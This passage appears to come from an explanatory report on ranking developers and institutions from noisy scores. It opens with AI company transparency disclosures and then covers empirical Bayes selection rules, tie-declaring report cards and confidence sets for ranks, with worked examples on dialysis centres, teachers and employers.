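The original argument works best for practices that a company must know about. DeepSeek, for example, knows whether it has a whistleblowing policy and could easily publish one. Dye's version fits test results better, because a company may not have run the test. But a rater who wants to know whether a company tests its models should not give it the benefit of the doubt for having no results, because failing to run a test it could easily have run is the behavior the rater is trying to detect.

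Disclosure can also hurt a company. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies that report risks may expose themselves to lawsuits. Google told them that disclosing the computing power behind its models could help competitors and attackers. Anthropic, which ranks first in the AI Safety Index, gave a standard reply about proprietary information on 27 of the 100 indicators. One company that declined to write a transparency report said its team was too busy. A reader who automatically took silence as a bad sign would misjudge at least some of these cases.

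Legal differences can also affect what developers publish. American developers often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers pay more attention to regulations, official standards and even draft rules. Chinese law requires some companies to register their algorithms and assess security before release, so regulators may hold evidence that outsiders never see. The Future of Life Institute considers it unclear whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft rules. It also reports that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. The legal difference can therefore explain why a Chinese developer publishes few promises, but it is little evidence that the company tests for catastrophic dangers.

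A company's score on the transparency index can depend heavily on whether it cooperates. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, while the six whose reports were written by the index team scored 25. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to private information that companies could include in their own reports but the team could not find. On 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

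They also suggest that the companies that declined may be more secretive. To test this, they looked at six indicators that the team could score without help, using public material such as a model's terms of use. The companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. This gap is proportionally smaller than the one in the overall scores, which suggests that secretiveness explains part of the overall difference and access to private information explains much of the rest.

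IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also raise the average of 54 considerably. The other four companies that wrote their own reports, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged only about 36. Anthropic, whose report the team wrote, scored higher than any of those four, but it had corresponded extensively with the team about the draft.

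## What does a compound-decision ranking rule do?

A compound-decision rule uses the scores of a whole group to judge each member. It first estimates how latent merit varies across the group, then uses that estimate to infer each member's merit from its noisy score. Finally, it selects the ranking or selection with the lowest expected loss, or penalty for mistakes, for the group as a whole. The method goes back to a problem that the statistician Herbert Robbins posed in 1951.

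### Robbins's problem

Robbins imagined a group in which each member's latent merit is either +1 or −1. The errors in the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard error of 1. The task is to guess every member's merit. The loss is the average absolute error of the guesses, which is twice the share of wrong guesses.

The obvious rule is to guess +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one. It fails when the error is larger than 1 in the wrong direction, which happens 15.9% of the time. Robbins showed that this rule is minimax, meaning that no other rule has a lower expected loss in the worst case, which is an even split between +1s and −1s. This holds for groups of any size.

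But the scores may show that the worst case doesn't apply. If nearly all of them are positive, most members are probably +1s. A slightly negative score is then more likely to come from a +1 whose score was lowered by noise than from a −1.

Let *p* be the share of +1s in the group, and let φ be the standard bell curve. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a member with score *y* is a +1 are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × φ(*y* − 1)/φ(*y* + 1) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × e²ʸ.

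The better guess is +1 when these odds are greater than 1, which happens when

*y* > ½ log[(1 − *p*)/*p*].

If *p* is 90%, the cut-off falls from 0 to about −1.10. The new rule misjudges 1.8% of the +1s and 54% of the −1s, for an overall error rate of 7.0%, less than half that of the obvious rule.

The statistician doesn't know *p* but can estimate it from the scores. The average merit in the group is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and in a big group the errors largely cancel out, so the average score is close to this value. An average score of 0.8 therefore suggests that *p* is about 90%. With 1,000 members, this estimate has a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points. Gu and Koenker instead use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the *p* that makes the observed scores most probable.

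If the group really is evenly split, the cut-off is 0 and the new rule matches the obvious one. In a large group, using everyone's scores therefore does almost no worse than the obvious rule in the worst case and can do much better otherwise.

However, the new rule does not benefit all members equally. When 90% of the group are +1s, it misjudges 54% of the −1s, compared with 16% under the obvious rule. These mistakes add little to the loss because −1s are rare and the loss is an average over everyone. The new rule may be fine for sorting thousands of genes, but it is harder to defend to a hospital that is much better or worse than most others.

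### Why other members' scores help

Robbins stressed that the cases need not be related. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) recalls his example, in which one observation concerns a butterfly in Ecuador, another an oyster in Maryland and a third the temperature of a star. The paper calls this a bit disingenuous, because Robbins had already assumed that all the observations had the same statistical form.

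The mathematical reason is simple. Consider a rule that applies the same formula to every member's score, and let *R*(θ) be its expected loss on a member with merit θ. The average expected loss over a group of *n* members is

[*R*(θ₁) + *R*(θ₂) + … + *R*(θₙ)]/*n*.

This is also the expected loss on one member picked at random from the group. A Bayesian statistician would treat that member's merit as random, with a prior distribution that gives how likely each value is before the score is known. Here the right prior is the actual distribution of merit in the group. *On the Minimum Attainable Risk in Permutation Invariant Problems* (2021) describes this link between the two problems as Robbins's main insight.

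Empirical Bayes methods estimate that distribution from the scores and use it as the prior. This answers a common objection to Bayesian methods, that the prior is just someone's opinion. But someone must still decide which developers belong in the group, and adding several weak ones will lower the estimates for the rest.

The benefit extends beyond merits of +1 and −1. If merit can take any value and the loss is the total squared error, taking each score at face value is inadmissible for groups of three or more, as Weinstein (2019) explains in *On Optimal Solutions to Compound Statistical Decision Problems*. This means that some other rule never has a higher expected loss, whatever the true merits are, and has a lower one for some merits.

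### Estimating the distribution of merit

In most groups, merit takes more than two values, so the statistician must estimate a whole distribution instead of a single share. The scores are more spread out than the merits because each contains error. If *G* is the distribution of merit and every score has a standard error of 1, the density of scores is

*f*(*y*) = ∫ φ(*y* − θ) d*G*(θ).

Many studies in economics assume that *G* is normal, which leaves only its mean and variance to estimate. Nonparametric maximum likelihood makes no assumption about the shape. Out of all possible distributions, it finds the one that makes the observed scores most probable. A simple way to calculate it has four steps:

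1. List many possible merit values across the range of the scores, and give them equal weights that add up to 1.
2. For each member, use its score, its standard error and the current weights to calculate the probability of each merit value.
3. Average these probabilities over all members, and use the averages as the new weights.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the weights stop changing.

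Suppose that three members score 0, 0.4 and 3, each with a standard error of 1, and that the only possible merit values are 0 and 3. If the two values start with equal weights, the probabilities that the members have a merit of 3 are 1.1%, 3.6% and 98.9%. These average 34.5%, which becomes the new weight on 3. Repeating the calculation with this weight gives 33.5%, and further rounds settle at 33.4%.

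With a fine grid of possible values, most of the weights shrink to nearly zero, leaving the final estimate concentrated on a few separate values. The number of these values typically grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Gu and Koenker value this method partly because it doesn't require choosing how complicated the distribution should be. They recommend smoothing the estimate slightly afterwards, since real merit is unlikely to take only a few exact values.

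This method has two weaknesses. The later calculations treat the estimated distribution as if it were exact, which is risky in a small group. The basic version for scores of unequal precision also assumes that merit is unrelated to the standard errors. That would be false if, for example, small hospitals had both noisier scores and worse care. Gu and Koenker offer another version that allows for such a link, but it needs repeated measurements of each member.

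### Three ways to rank A and B

Even after the statistician has a distribution of merit, the ranking depends on its purpose. Suppose merit in a large group is normally distributed with a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Member A scores 2.3 with a standard error of 0.2, and member B scores 2.6 with a standard error of 0.8.

B has the higher raw score, but B's score is also much more likely to be high by luck. The posterior mean, which is the expected merit given the data, corrects for this through shrinkage. It pulls each score towards the group's mean, and pulls harder when the score is noisier. If the group has mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, a score *y* with standard error *s* has a posterior mean of

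*m* + [*t*²/(*t*² + *s*²)](*y* − *m*).

A is 1.0 above the group's mean and keeps a fraction 0.94 of that lead, which gives a posterior mean of 2.24. B is 1.3 above the mean and keeps a fraction 0.5 of its lead, which gives 1.95.

The posterior tail probability is the probability, given the data, that a member's merit exceeds a chosen cut-off. The posterior standard deviation of merit is 0.19 for A and 0.57 for B. With a cut-off of 2.5, the tail probability is about 9% for A and 17% for B.

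| Ranking by | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.3 | 2.6 | B |
| Posterior mean | 2.24 | 1.95 | A |
| Probability that merit exceeds 2.5 | 9% | 17% | B |

A's score is precise enough to almost rule out a merit above 2.5, while B's is too imprecise to rule out much. So although A has a 69% chance of being better than B, B is more likely to be outstanding. B is also more likely to be mediocre, with a 5% chance of a merit below 1.0, compared with practically none for A.

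The better choice therefore depends on the loss function, the formula that sets the penalty for each mistake. The posterior mean is best if the benefit of selecting a member is proportional to its merit. For example, a patient choosing between two hospitals would normally want A. The tail probability is best if only clearing the cut-off matters, as it might for a prize committee looking for exceptional talent. Ranking by raw score treats both members' evidence as equally reliable, so it puts B first for no good reason.

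The cut-off matters too, because it can reverse the order on tail probability.

| Cut-off | Share of the group above it | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 19% | 89% | 46% |
| 2.33 | 10% | 33% | 25% |
| 2.50 | 7% | 9% | 17% |
| 2.62 | 5% | 3% | 12% |

A is more likely than B to be in the top 10%, but B is more likely to be in the top 5%. Their order reverses at a cut-off of about 2.39.

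The three rules would rank A and B in the same order if both had the same standard error. Gu and Koenker prove that this always holds, because a higher score then raises both the posterior mean and the tail probability. All three rules would also put either A or B first, however weak the evidence, since none of them declares a tie unless the values are exactly equal.

### Limits on the number selected and on mistakes

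Gu and Koenker study how to select the best members of a group, rather than how to rank everyone. Their main rule tries to miss as few of the truly best members as possible, subject to two limits. The first is a quota on how many can be selected, such as 5% of the group. The same quota sets the cut-off for merit, which is the level that only 5% of the group exceed. The second limit is on the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected members whose true merit is below the cut-off.

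The rule sorts members by tail probability and selects from the top until the next member would break one of the limits. Suppose the four highest probabilities are 95%, 85%, 70% and 40%, the quota is four, and at most 20% of the selections may be false. These members have a 5%, 15%, 30% and 60% chance of being false selections. The average is 17% for the first three and 28% for all four, so the rule selects three and leaves one place empty.

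Ranking by the probability of being above average, or above zero, can work much worse than ranking by tail probability. In one of Gu and Koenker's examples, 85% of members have a merit of −1, 10% have 0.5 and 5% have 5. The goal is to find the 5s, with a quota of 5% and at most 10% false selections. Selecting by tail probability finds 69% of them, while selecting by the probability that merit is above zero finds only 39%, because it ranks members who are certainly a little above zero ahead of members who may be far above it.

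Tail probabilities can also produce odd results when the quota changes. Gu and Koenker's *Supplement to "Invidious Comparisons"* (2023) describes a group in which merit is −1 for 85% of members, 2 for 10% and 5 for 5%. Ranking by tail probability selects some members with noisy scores when the quota is 5% but not when it is 6%.

With a quota of 5%, the aim is to select only the 5s, so it is worth taking a chance on a noisy but very high score. With a quota of 6%, some of the 2s must be included, and the main danger is selecting a −1 by mistake, which noisy scores make more likely. A member with a noisy but very high score can therefore be selected at 5% and dropped at 6%. This cannot happen if merit is normally distributed and the quota is the only constraint, or if members are ranked by posterior mean. A publisher of letter grades could find it awkward to explain why a member lost its A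 when the quota for As went up.

Nicholas Henderson and Michael Newton, who had earlier proposed ranking by tail probability, suggested ranking each member by the smallest quota at which it would be selected. This produces a single list, but Gu and Koenker see no compelling reason in decision theory to rank this way and prefer to keep ranking and selection separate.

### How well can any rule do?

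Gu and Koenker also study an "oracle", a hypothetical rule that knows the exact distribution of merit, to find out how much a better method could achieve. They assume merit is normally distributed, every score is equally precise, and the goal is to select the top 10%. The next table shows how often even the oracle gets it wrong, and its last column shows how far below the cut-off a typical false selection is.

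| Variance of merit divided by variance of error | False selections | Median shortfall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 36% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.25 |

When the errors are as large as the differences in merit, more than half of the selected members do not belong in the top 10%. Choosing at random would be much worse, with 90% of the selections false. No analysis of the same scores could improve on the oracle, but four times as much independent evidence would raise the ratio of merit variance to error variance from 1 to 4 and lower the share of false selections to 32%.

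Mistakes near the cut-off are unavoidable and often harmless, because a member just below it is almost as good as one just above. In the first row of the table, though, a fifth of the false selections are about one standard deviation or more below the cut-off, so they are clearly worse than the members the rule was meant to find.

Selection is easier when a few members are far better than the rest. In a simulation, Gu and Koenker drew merit from several distributions, some with many extreme values and one that was almost normal. The rules selected far fewer of the best members as the distribution came closer to normal. Rules that estimated the distribution from the scores did nearly as well as the oracle. Shrinkage based on an assumed normal distribution did well when merit was almost normal, but it missed many of the best members when extreme values were common.

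### Teachers in Los Angeles

A second simulation by Gu and Koenker used a distribution of teacher quality estimated from the test scores of pupils in Los Angeles. They generated 100 samples of 10,000 imaginary teachers and tried to identify the worst ones, because some policy proposals call for dismissing the worst teachers. The table shows the results for the worst 5%. The limit on false selections, where there is one, is also 5%.

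| Rule | Limit on false selections | Share of teachers selected | Share of the true worst 5% found | False selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail probability, oracle | Yes | 2.9% | 55% | 5% |
| Posterior mean, oracle | Yes | 2.7% | 52% | 5% |
| Tail probability, estimated distribution | Yes | 2.7% | 52% | 4% |
| Posterior mean, assumed normal | Yes | 2.2% | 42% | 3% |
| Posterior mean, assumed normal | No | 5.0% | 80% | 21% |
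| Raw score | No | 5.0% | 79% | 22% |
| p-value | No | 5.0% | 54% | 47% |

With the limit in place, even the oracle finds only about half of the worst teachers. Ranking by tail probability helps a little, and estimating the distribution instead of assuming it is normal helps more. The limit has the largest effect. Without it, the rules find about 80% of the worst teachers, but more than a fifth of those they select are not in that group.

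The raw score does almost as well here as the standard shrinkage method, which economists often use to evaluate teachers. Ranking by p-value does much worse. A p-value measures how strong the evidence is that a teacher is below average, so ranking by it tends to pick out teachers who are slightly below average but have very precise scores.

The rules that estimate the distribution sometimes exceed the limit in practice. One that used a different smoothing method had 6% false selections instead of 5%. The rule that assumed a normal distribution had 8% when the aim was to find the worst 10%. Gu and Koenker prove that their estimated rules come to meet the limits and match the oracle as the group grows without bound, but this is a weaker guarantee for a group of ordinary size.

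The choice between the posterior mean and the tail probability matters more when the precision of the measurements is related to merit. The supplement simulates groups of 50,000 in which merit is −1, 4 or 5, with nine measurements of each member. Members with a merit of 4 have the steadiest measurements, so a member with high but very steady measurements is more likely to be a 4 than a 5. With a quota of 5% and a 10% limit on false selections, ranking by tail probability selects 70% of the 5s and ranking by posterior mean selects 58%. The posterior mean does worse because it gives many of the steady members, including some of the 5s, an estimate close to 4.

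### When the model of merit is wrong

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Selection Decisions*, warn that a wrong model of merit can lead to bad selections, for example if it has the wrong shape or ignores a link between merit and precision. They add that better estimates of merit do not necessarily lead to better selections, because the estimates may improve only for members who were never close to the cut-off.

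Their main example is a programme that recommends neighbourhoods to families with housing vouchers. The net benefit of selecting a neighbourhood is its merit minus a fixed cost. If the cost were 2, the programme should select A, whose posterior mean is 2.24, but not B, whose posterior mean is 1.95. This loss function sets no quota, so the programme could select many neighbourhoods or none.

Chen and colleagues estimate how much benefit a selection rule would bring without assuming any distribution of merit. Averaging the selected members' scores, minus the cost, would overestimate the benefit, because members whose errors raised their scores are more likely to be selected. Their method subtracts a correction for this bias. The correction comes mostly from members near the cut-off and is larger when their scores are noisier.

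A statistician can then compare many rules and use the one with the highest estimated benefit. If those rules include a simple one, such as selecting everyone whose raw score exceeds the cost, the chosen rule should do at least about as well as the simple one in a large group. The method doesn't need an accurate model of merit, but it does need many members, known standard errors and errors that are close to normal.

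### Kidney dialysis centres

Gu and Koenker also applied their rules to 3,230 kidney dialysis centres in the United States, using records from 2004 to 2018. Each centre's score is based on the ratio of patient deaths to the number expected given how ill the patients were. They took the square root of this ratio, which makes the errors roughly normal with a standard error of 1/(2√*d*), where *d* is the expected number of deaths. The standard error is therefore 0.10 for a centre with 25 expected deaths and 0.05 for one with 100.

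The official ratings give five stars, which Gu and Koenker call an A, to 22% of centres. In the data from 2004 to 2006, 22% is 711 centres. They estimate that 43% of the centres selected by raw score did not truly belong in the best 22%, and the figure was the same for standard shrinkage. When they selected by tail probability and allowed at most 20% false selections, only 230 centres received an A.

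The rules' selections differed much less when they all filled the same quota of centres. Compared with ranking by raw score, ranking by tail probability added a few centres with precise scores and dropped a few with noisy ones. Compared with standard shrinkage, it selected a few more centres with noisy scores. The estimated shares of false selections were also similar across the rules.

| Group to select | Raw score | Standard shrinkage | Tail probability |
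|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 4% on mortality | 61.1% | 59.5% | 58.9% |
| Lowest 10% | 56.5% | 55.2% | 55.0% |
| Lowest 25% | 39.3% | 39.1% | 39.0% |
| Highest 4% | 54.4% | 52.1% | 51.7% |
| Highest 10% | 48.1% | 47.3% | 47.1% |
| Highest 25% | 35.2% | 34.9% | 34.9% |

For the 4% of centres with the lowest mortality (about 129), using tail probabilities instead of raw scores would prevent only about three false selections, and more than 70 would remain. In this case, the choice of formula mattered far less than leaving most of the quota empty.

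Nobody knows the true quality of these centres, so these error rates depend on the estimated distribution of merit. They also depend on the expected numbers of deaths being accurate. If the adjustment for patients' health missed something important, a centre with unusually ill patients would look worse than it is, and none of the rules would correct for that.

To see how stable the grades were, Gu and Koenker ranked the centres by tail probability in five successive three-year periods. They gave 22% of centres an A, 30% a B, 35% a C, 9% a D and 4% an F. Each row of the table below shows what happened to centres with a given grade in the following period.

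| Grade | Next grade A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 33% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 36% | 33% | 6% | 1% |
| C | 12% | 29% | 44% | 11% | 4% |
| D | 6% | 18% | 44% | 21% | 11% |
| F | 2% | 9% | 35% | 22% | 33% |

Fewer than half of the A centres kept their grade, and 45% of the F centres rose to a C or better. Some centres may really have changed, but much of the movement is probably noise, given how many false selections the rules make in a single period. The grades were still informative, since only 23% of A centres fell to a C or lower in the next period, whereas 48% of all centres had such a grade.

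## When should a ranking declare a tie?

Ranking by posterior mean or tail probability orders practically every pair, however weak the evidence. Economists have proposed two ways to avoid this. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, rank one employer above another only when that order is likely enough to be right, and otherwise usually give both the same grade. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, calculate the range of positions each member of a group could hold. Their method separates two members only when the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

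### An experiment on 97 employers

Kline and colleagues graded large American companies on how they treat Black job applicants. Between October 2019 and April 2021, they sent about 84,000 fictitious applications to 11,000 entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications. In each pair, the researchers randomly assigned a distinctively white name to one application and a distinctively Black name to the other. They recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

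A company's contact gap is roughly the percentage by which it contacts white applicants more often than Black ones (formally, the difference between the logarithms of the two contact rates). Kline and colleagues left out 11 companies with too little data and found an average gap of about 10% across the other 97. But the average standard error was also about 10 percentage points, while the true gaps had an estimated standard deviation of only 7 points. Chance alone could explain why 21 companies appeared to favour Black applicants.

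Companies with larger standard errors also tended to have larger gaps, so Kline and colleagues modelled the link between conduct and precision. Standard shrinkage, which ignores this link, ranked the companies much worse than the raw scores did, because it heavily shrinks the noisiest scores, which here needed the least shrinking.

### When is an order a good bet?

Take two companies, A and B, and let π be the probability, given the data, that A's contact gap is really the larger. Suppose that a correct order earns λ points, a wrong order costs 1 point and a tie earns nothing. Giving A the worse grade then has an expected payoff of

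λπ − (1 − π).

This is positive when π is greater than 1/(1 + λ). By the same reasoning, B should get the worse grade if 1 − π is greater than 1/(1 + λ). If neither condition holds, the two companies should tie.

Kline and colleagues let λ take any value from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, a correct order gains as much as a wrong one loses, so the threshold for ordering a pair is 50% and the rule orders every pair. They chose λ = 0.25, where a wrong order loses four times as much as a correct one gains, so the threshold is 80%. At λ = 0, a correct order gains nothing, so every company gets the same grade.

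They also suggest how a publisher could choose λ. Imagine readers who use the grades to pick the less biased of two companies. If the companies tie, a share *q* of readers know enough to pick correctly anyway and the rest guess, so (1 + *q*)/2 of them get it right. A correct order raises that share to 1, a gain of (1 − *q*)/2. A wrong order lowers it to 0, a loss of (1 + *q*)/2. Dividing the gain by the loss gives

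λ = (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

A λ of 0.25 therefore suits an audience in which 60% of readers are informed. Publishers with better-informed readers should declare more ties, because a wrong order harms those readers more. This assumes that informed readers follow the grades even when they know better, which seems doubtful for experts.

For a whole group, the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order minus λ times the share in the right order. At λ = 1, this is Kendall's tau with the sign reversed. Every pair counts equally, so putting two nearly identical companies in the wrong order is as bad as swapping the best and the worst. In an appendix, Kline and colleagues also develop a version that gives more weight to mistakes between companies that are further apart.

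### Making the pairs agree

The 80% rule can produce decisions that no set of grades can express. In an example from Kline and colleagues, the beliefs about three companies follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. There is a 92% chance that A is above C, but only a 76% chance that A is above B, and the same chance that B is above C. The rule therefore separates A from C but ties B with both. But if B shares a grade with both A and C, then A and C must also share a grade.

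Kline and colleagues solve this by searching for the grades with the lowest expected loss over all pairs together. They use an integer linear program, which assigns each pair either an order or a tie, subject to constraints on every group of three companies that rule out contradictions. With only three companies, the main options are easy to compare by hand.

| Grades | Expected payoff over the three pairs, λ = 0.25 |
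|---|---|
| All three tied | 0 |
| A above B and C, which tie | 0.10 |
| A and B, which tie, above C | 0.10 |
| A above B, B above C | 0.05 |

The two best options each separate B from a company that the evidence cannot distinguish from it. They are equally good because B is exactly in the middle. B would join A in the upper grade if its mean rose to 1.1, and C in the lower grade if its mean fell to 0.9. A small change in the evidence can therefore move a company by a whole grade.

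With weaker evidence, the search merges companies instead. Suppose the means are 1.3, 0.65 and 0. The probability that A is above C is now 82%, which would be enough to separate them if they were considered alone. But separating them also requires separating B from either A or C, and the probability that this order is correct is only 68%. The expected loss from separating B is larger than the gain from ordering A and C, so all three get the same grade.

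Such chains occur in the real data. The rule could not separate the company in ninth place from those in fourth and 49th place, although it could clearly separate fourth from 49th. Kline and colleagues write that, in most cases, resolving these conflicts raised the certainty needed to order a pair to more than 80%.

### What the report card found

The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2024. The table gives that year's results, first from each company's own data and then with information about its industry added.

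| | Without industry | With industry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grades | 3 | 4 |
| Companies with the worst grade | 2 | 9 |
| Companies with the best grade | 14 | 11 |
| Expected share of pairs in the wrong order | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Variation in contact gaps that the grades explain | 25% | 70% |
| Expected tau with the true order | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The error rate of 3.9% is low mainly because tied pairs cannot be wrong. Without industry information, 81 of the 97 companies share the middle grade, and only about 28% of pairs have different grades. About 14% of those pairs are probably in the wrong order. With industry information, the method orders about 57% of pairs, about 10% of them wrongly. Ranking all 97 companies without ties or industry information would have raised tau from 0.21 to 0.46 but put 27% of pairs in the wrong order.

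In an earlier draft with the same title, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) used the same experiment and the same λ. They also got three grades without industry and four with it, but those grades explained only 19% and 47% of the variation. Tau was 0.21 without industry and 0.32 with it, and the expected error rate with industry was 5.2%. For the 2024 version, they regrouped the industries so that each contained at least three of the companies. The regrouping probably explains part of the improvement with industry, because the old groups predicted companies' conduct less well. How much a report card appears to reveal can therefore depend heavily on how the researchers group its members.

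Adding industry information moved Disney from the middle grade to the worst. In Disney's own data, the gap was −12% (in favour of Black applicants), with a standard error of 24 points. But most of the sampled Disney jobs were in shops, and retailers of its type discriminated heavily on average. The worst grade therefore rests mostly on other companies' data, and readers should know this. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that borrowing from the industry average improves accuracy overall but can mislead about companies that are unlike their industry.

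A smaller exercise gives better grounds for trusting the method, because the right answer was largely known. Kline and colleagues graded the 76 first names in the experiment by how often employers contacted applicants with each name. The method produced two grades without using information about which names were distinctively Black or white. In the higher grade, 35 of the 53 names were distinctively white, compared with 3 of the 23 in the lower grade.

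Grades like these only compare companies with each other, so the worst grade need not mean terrible conduct, nor the best grade fairness. The report card therefore shows each company's estimated gap, with an interval around it, beside its grade. In the version without industry, the average gap was 24% for companies with the worst grade and 3% for those with the best.

### Confidence sets for ranks

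Goldstein and Spiegelhalter proposed putting intervals around the ranks of schools and hospitals by resampling, which means redrawing the data many times and recording how the ranks change. PISA, an international programme of school tests, has used this approach to report a "range of ranks" for each country.

Mogstad and colleagues show that resampling can give misleading intervals for ranks when a group has more than two members and several are nearly equal. Whichever of these comes first probably owes its position partly to luck. Resampling starts from its lucky score and so keeps placing it near the top, which makes the resulting range of ranks too narrow and too favourable.

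Their own method works with the gaps between members:

1. For every pair, calculate the gap between the two scores and the standard error of that gap.
2. Simulate the errors many times. In each simulation, record the largest error in any gap, measured in standard errors.
3. Find the value that this largest error stays below in 95% of simulations, and treat a gap as clear only if it exceeds that many standard errors.
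4. A member's best possible rank is one plus the number of members clearly above it. Its worst possible rank is the size of the group minus the number clearly below it.

The range between those two positions is the member's confidence set. The probability that every member's set contains its true rank is about 95%, whatever the members' latent merit. The method needs no prior distribution, so it does not shrink members' scores towards the average. It needs accurate standard errors and, in its general form, large samples. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) develops sets that do not depend on large samples.

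A reader who cares about only one member can use a less demanding version that guarantees only that member's rank, which may give a narrower range. Another version lists every member that could be among the best two or the best ten.

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method with five American commuting zones, areas where people live and work. They rank the zones by upward mobility, a measure of how well children from poorer families do as adults.

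| Commuting zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4 to 5 |

Only Linton is clearly above Trenton and only Albany is clearly below it, so Trenton's rank is somewhere from 2 to 4. Jordan has the widest range of possible ranks because its score is the least precise.

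In larger applications, the sets vary greatly in width. For the PISA tests, Mogstad and colleagues find fairly narrow sets, especially at the top and bottom of the table, and wider ones in the middle. For the 2018 mathematics results, *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) places the United Kingdom between 7th and 23rd and Germany between 7th and 24th, while Mexico and Chile could each hold only two positions.

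The sets are also small for the 50 most populous commuting zones, but they become much less informative when the ranking includes every zone in the country or smaller areas such as counties. A programme in Seattle helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods in the top third of their county for estimated mobility, but Mogstad and colleagues found that a neighbourhood's place in that top third could simply reflect noise.

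Larger groups have wider sets partly because there are more pairs, and the guarantee has to cover all of them. The Bonferroni correction, a simple alternative to the simulation, divides the 5% error rate by the number of pairs. Five members form 10 pairs, and a gap between two of them must exceed about 2.8 standard errors to be clear. A hundred members form 4,950 pairs, so the gap must exceed about 4.4 standard errors.

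### Chained ties

Jordan cannot be distinguished from either Gordon or Albany, but Gordon is clearly above Albany. The gap is 0.6 standard errors between Gordon and Jordan, 1.6 between Jordan and Albany, and about 11 between Gordon and Albany.

Any sorting of these three places into tiers misreports at least one comparison. Putting all three in one tier hides the difference between Gordon and Albany, which the data establish beyond reasonable doubt. Putting Jordan with Gordon implies that Jordan is better than Albany, and putting it with Albany implies that it is worse than Gordon, but neither claim passes the test.

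If A is clearly above B and B is clearly above C, then A is always clearly above C, because the standard error of the gap between A and C is never larger than the sum of the other two standard errors. But small gaps can add up to a large one, so A can be clearly above C even when neither is clearly different from B. A weak order cannot represent this, because it sorts developers into tiers and treats "not clearly different" as "equal".

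A partial order can leave Jordan unranked against Gordon, Trenton and Albany. Linton is above everyone else, and Gordon and Trenton are both above Albany. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) shows how interval estimates define such a partial order, and the possible rankings are all the total orders that agree with it. Here, 8 of the 120 total orders do. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses Mogstad and colleagues' method to compare AI models and calls pairs left unranked "statistically unresolved", which is a better description than "tied".

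The partial order also does better by Kline and colleagues' own measure. In their three-company example, it would rank A above C and leave B unranked against both. If an unranked pair scores zero, as a tie does, the expected payoff is 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the best set of tiers, because the partial order doesn't have to place B in a tier.

The disadvantage of a partial order is that it doesn't give Jordan a grade to print. A list of possible ranks is easier to publish, but readers can misread it. Gordon's range and Albany's both include fourth place, so a reader who only checks for overlap would wrongly conclude that the two can't be ranked against each other.

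Whether a chain appears depends on how much certainty the ranker requires. Based on the scores without shrinkage, Jordan has about a 95% chance of being above Albany. The 80% rule would therefore separate them and produce three distinct tiers: Linton at the top; Gordon, Trenton and Jordan in the middle; and Albany at the bottom. Under the stricter test, Jordan could still be last.

### The exchange in *Econometrica*

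In January 2023, *Econometrica* published Gu and Koenker's paper on compound-decision ranking with three comments and a reply. The main disagreement was over what kind of mistake a ranking should guard against.

Hirano (2023), in *A Comment on "Invidious Comparisons"*, asked how the method relates to classical decision theory and discussed its treatment of scores as approximately normal. Gu and Koenker (2022), in *Reply*, conceded that their analysis falls between ordinary statistical inference and a full theory of decisions. They wrote that a better loss function would spell out the actual choices at stake, but that loss functions are hard to elicit from people. They answered "why not?" to the question of why every member's loss should count equally, because they saw no reason for the loss to distinguish between members when only the scores do.

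Patrick Kline, a co-author of the report card, raised more practical issues in *A Comment on "Invidious Comparisons"* (Kline, 2023). He warned against concentrating on ranks without also considering absolute standards of conduct. Gu and Koenker replied that ranking is inherently relative, so the legal system's search for absolute standards will often look "quixotic". That is a weak answer for anyone who has to decide whether a company broke the law, because even the best company in a bad group may have done so. Gu and Koenker mostly agreed with Kline's other points. They accepted that the shape of the distribution of merit largely determines how hard selection is, and that the assumed independence of merit and precision is critical. They left open how the loss should work when there are more than two grades.

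Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2022) made the most direct challenge in *Comment on "Invidious Comparisons"*. They limit the familywise error rate, the probability of making any wrong selection, whereas Gu and Koenker limit the false discovery rate.

They use the dismissal of teachers to explain the difference. Under their rule, a school authority could say that "with high probability, no teachers were fired incorrectly". It couldn't say this if it only kept the false discovery rate at 5%. In Gu and Koenker's Los Angeles simulation, even a rule based on the true distribution of quality would wrongly dismiss about 15 of every 290 teachers it selected. The 5% is also an average, so it guarantees only that the chance of more than a fifth of the dismissals being wrong is at most 25%.

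Mogstad and colleagues also object that Gu and Koenker's error rate averages over the possible merits of the members as well as over the noise in the scores. A teacher who sees her ability as fixed may find such a figure "irrelevant (or, indeed, even invidious)" when her own job is at risk.

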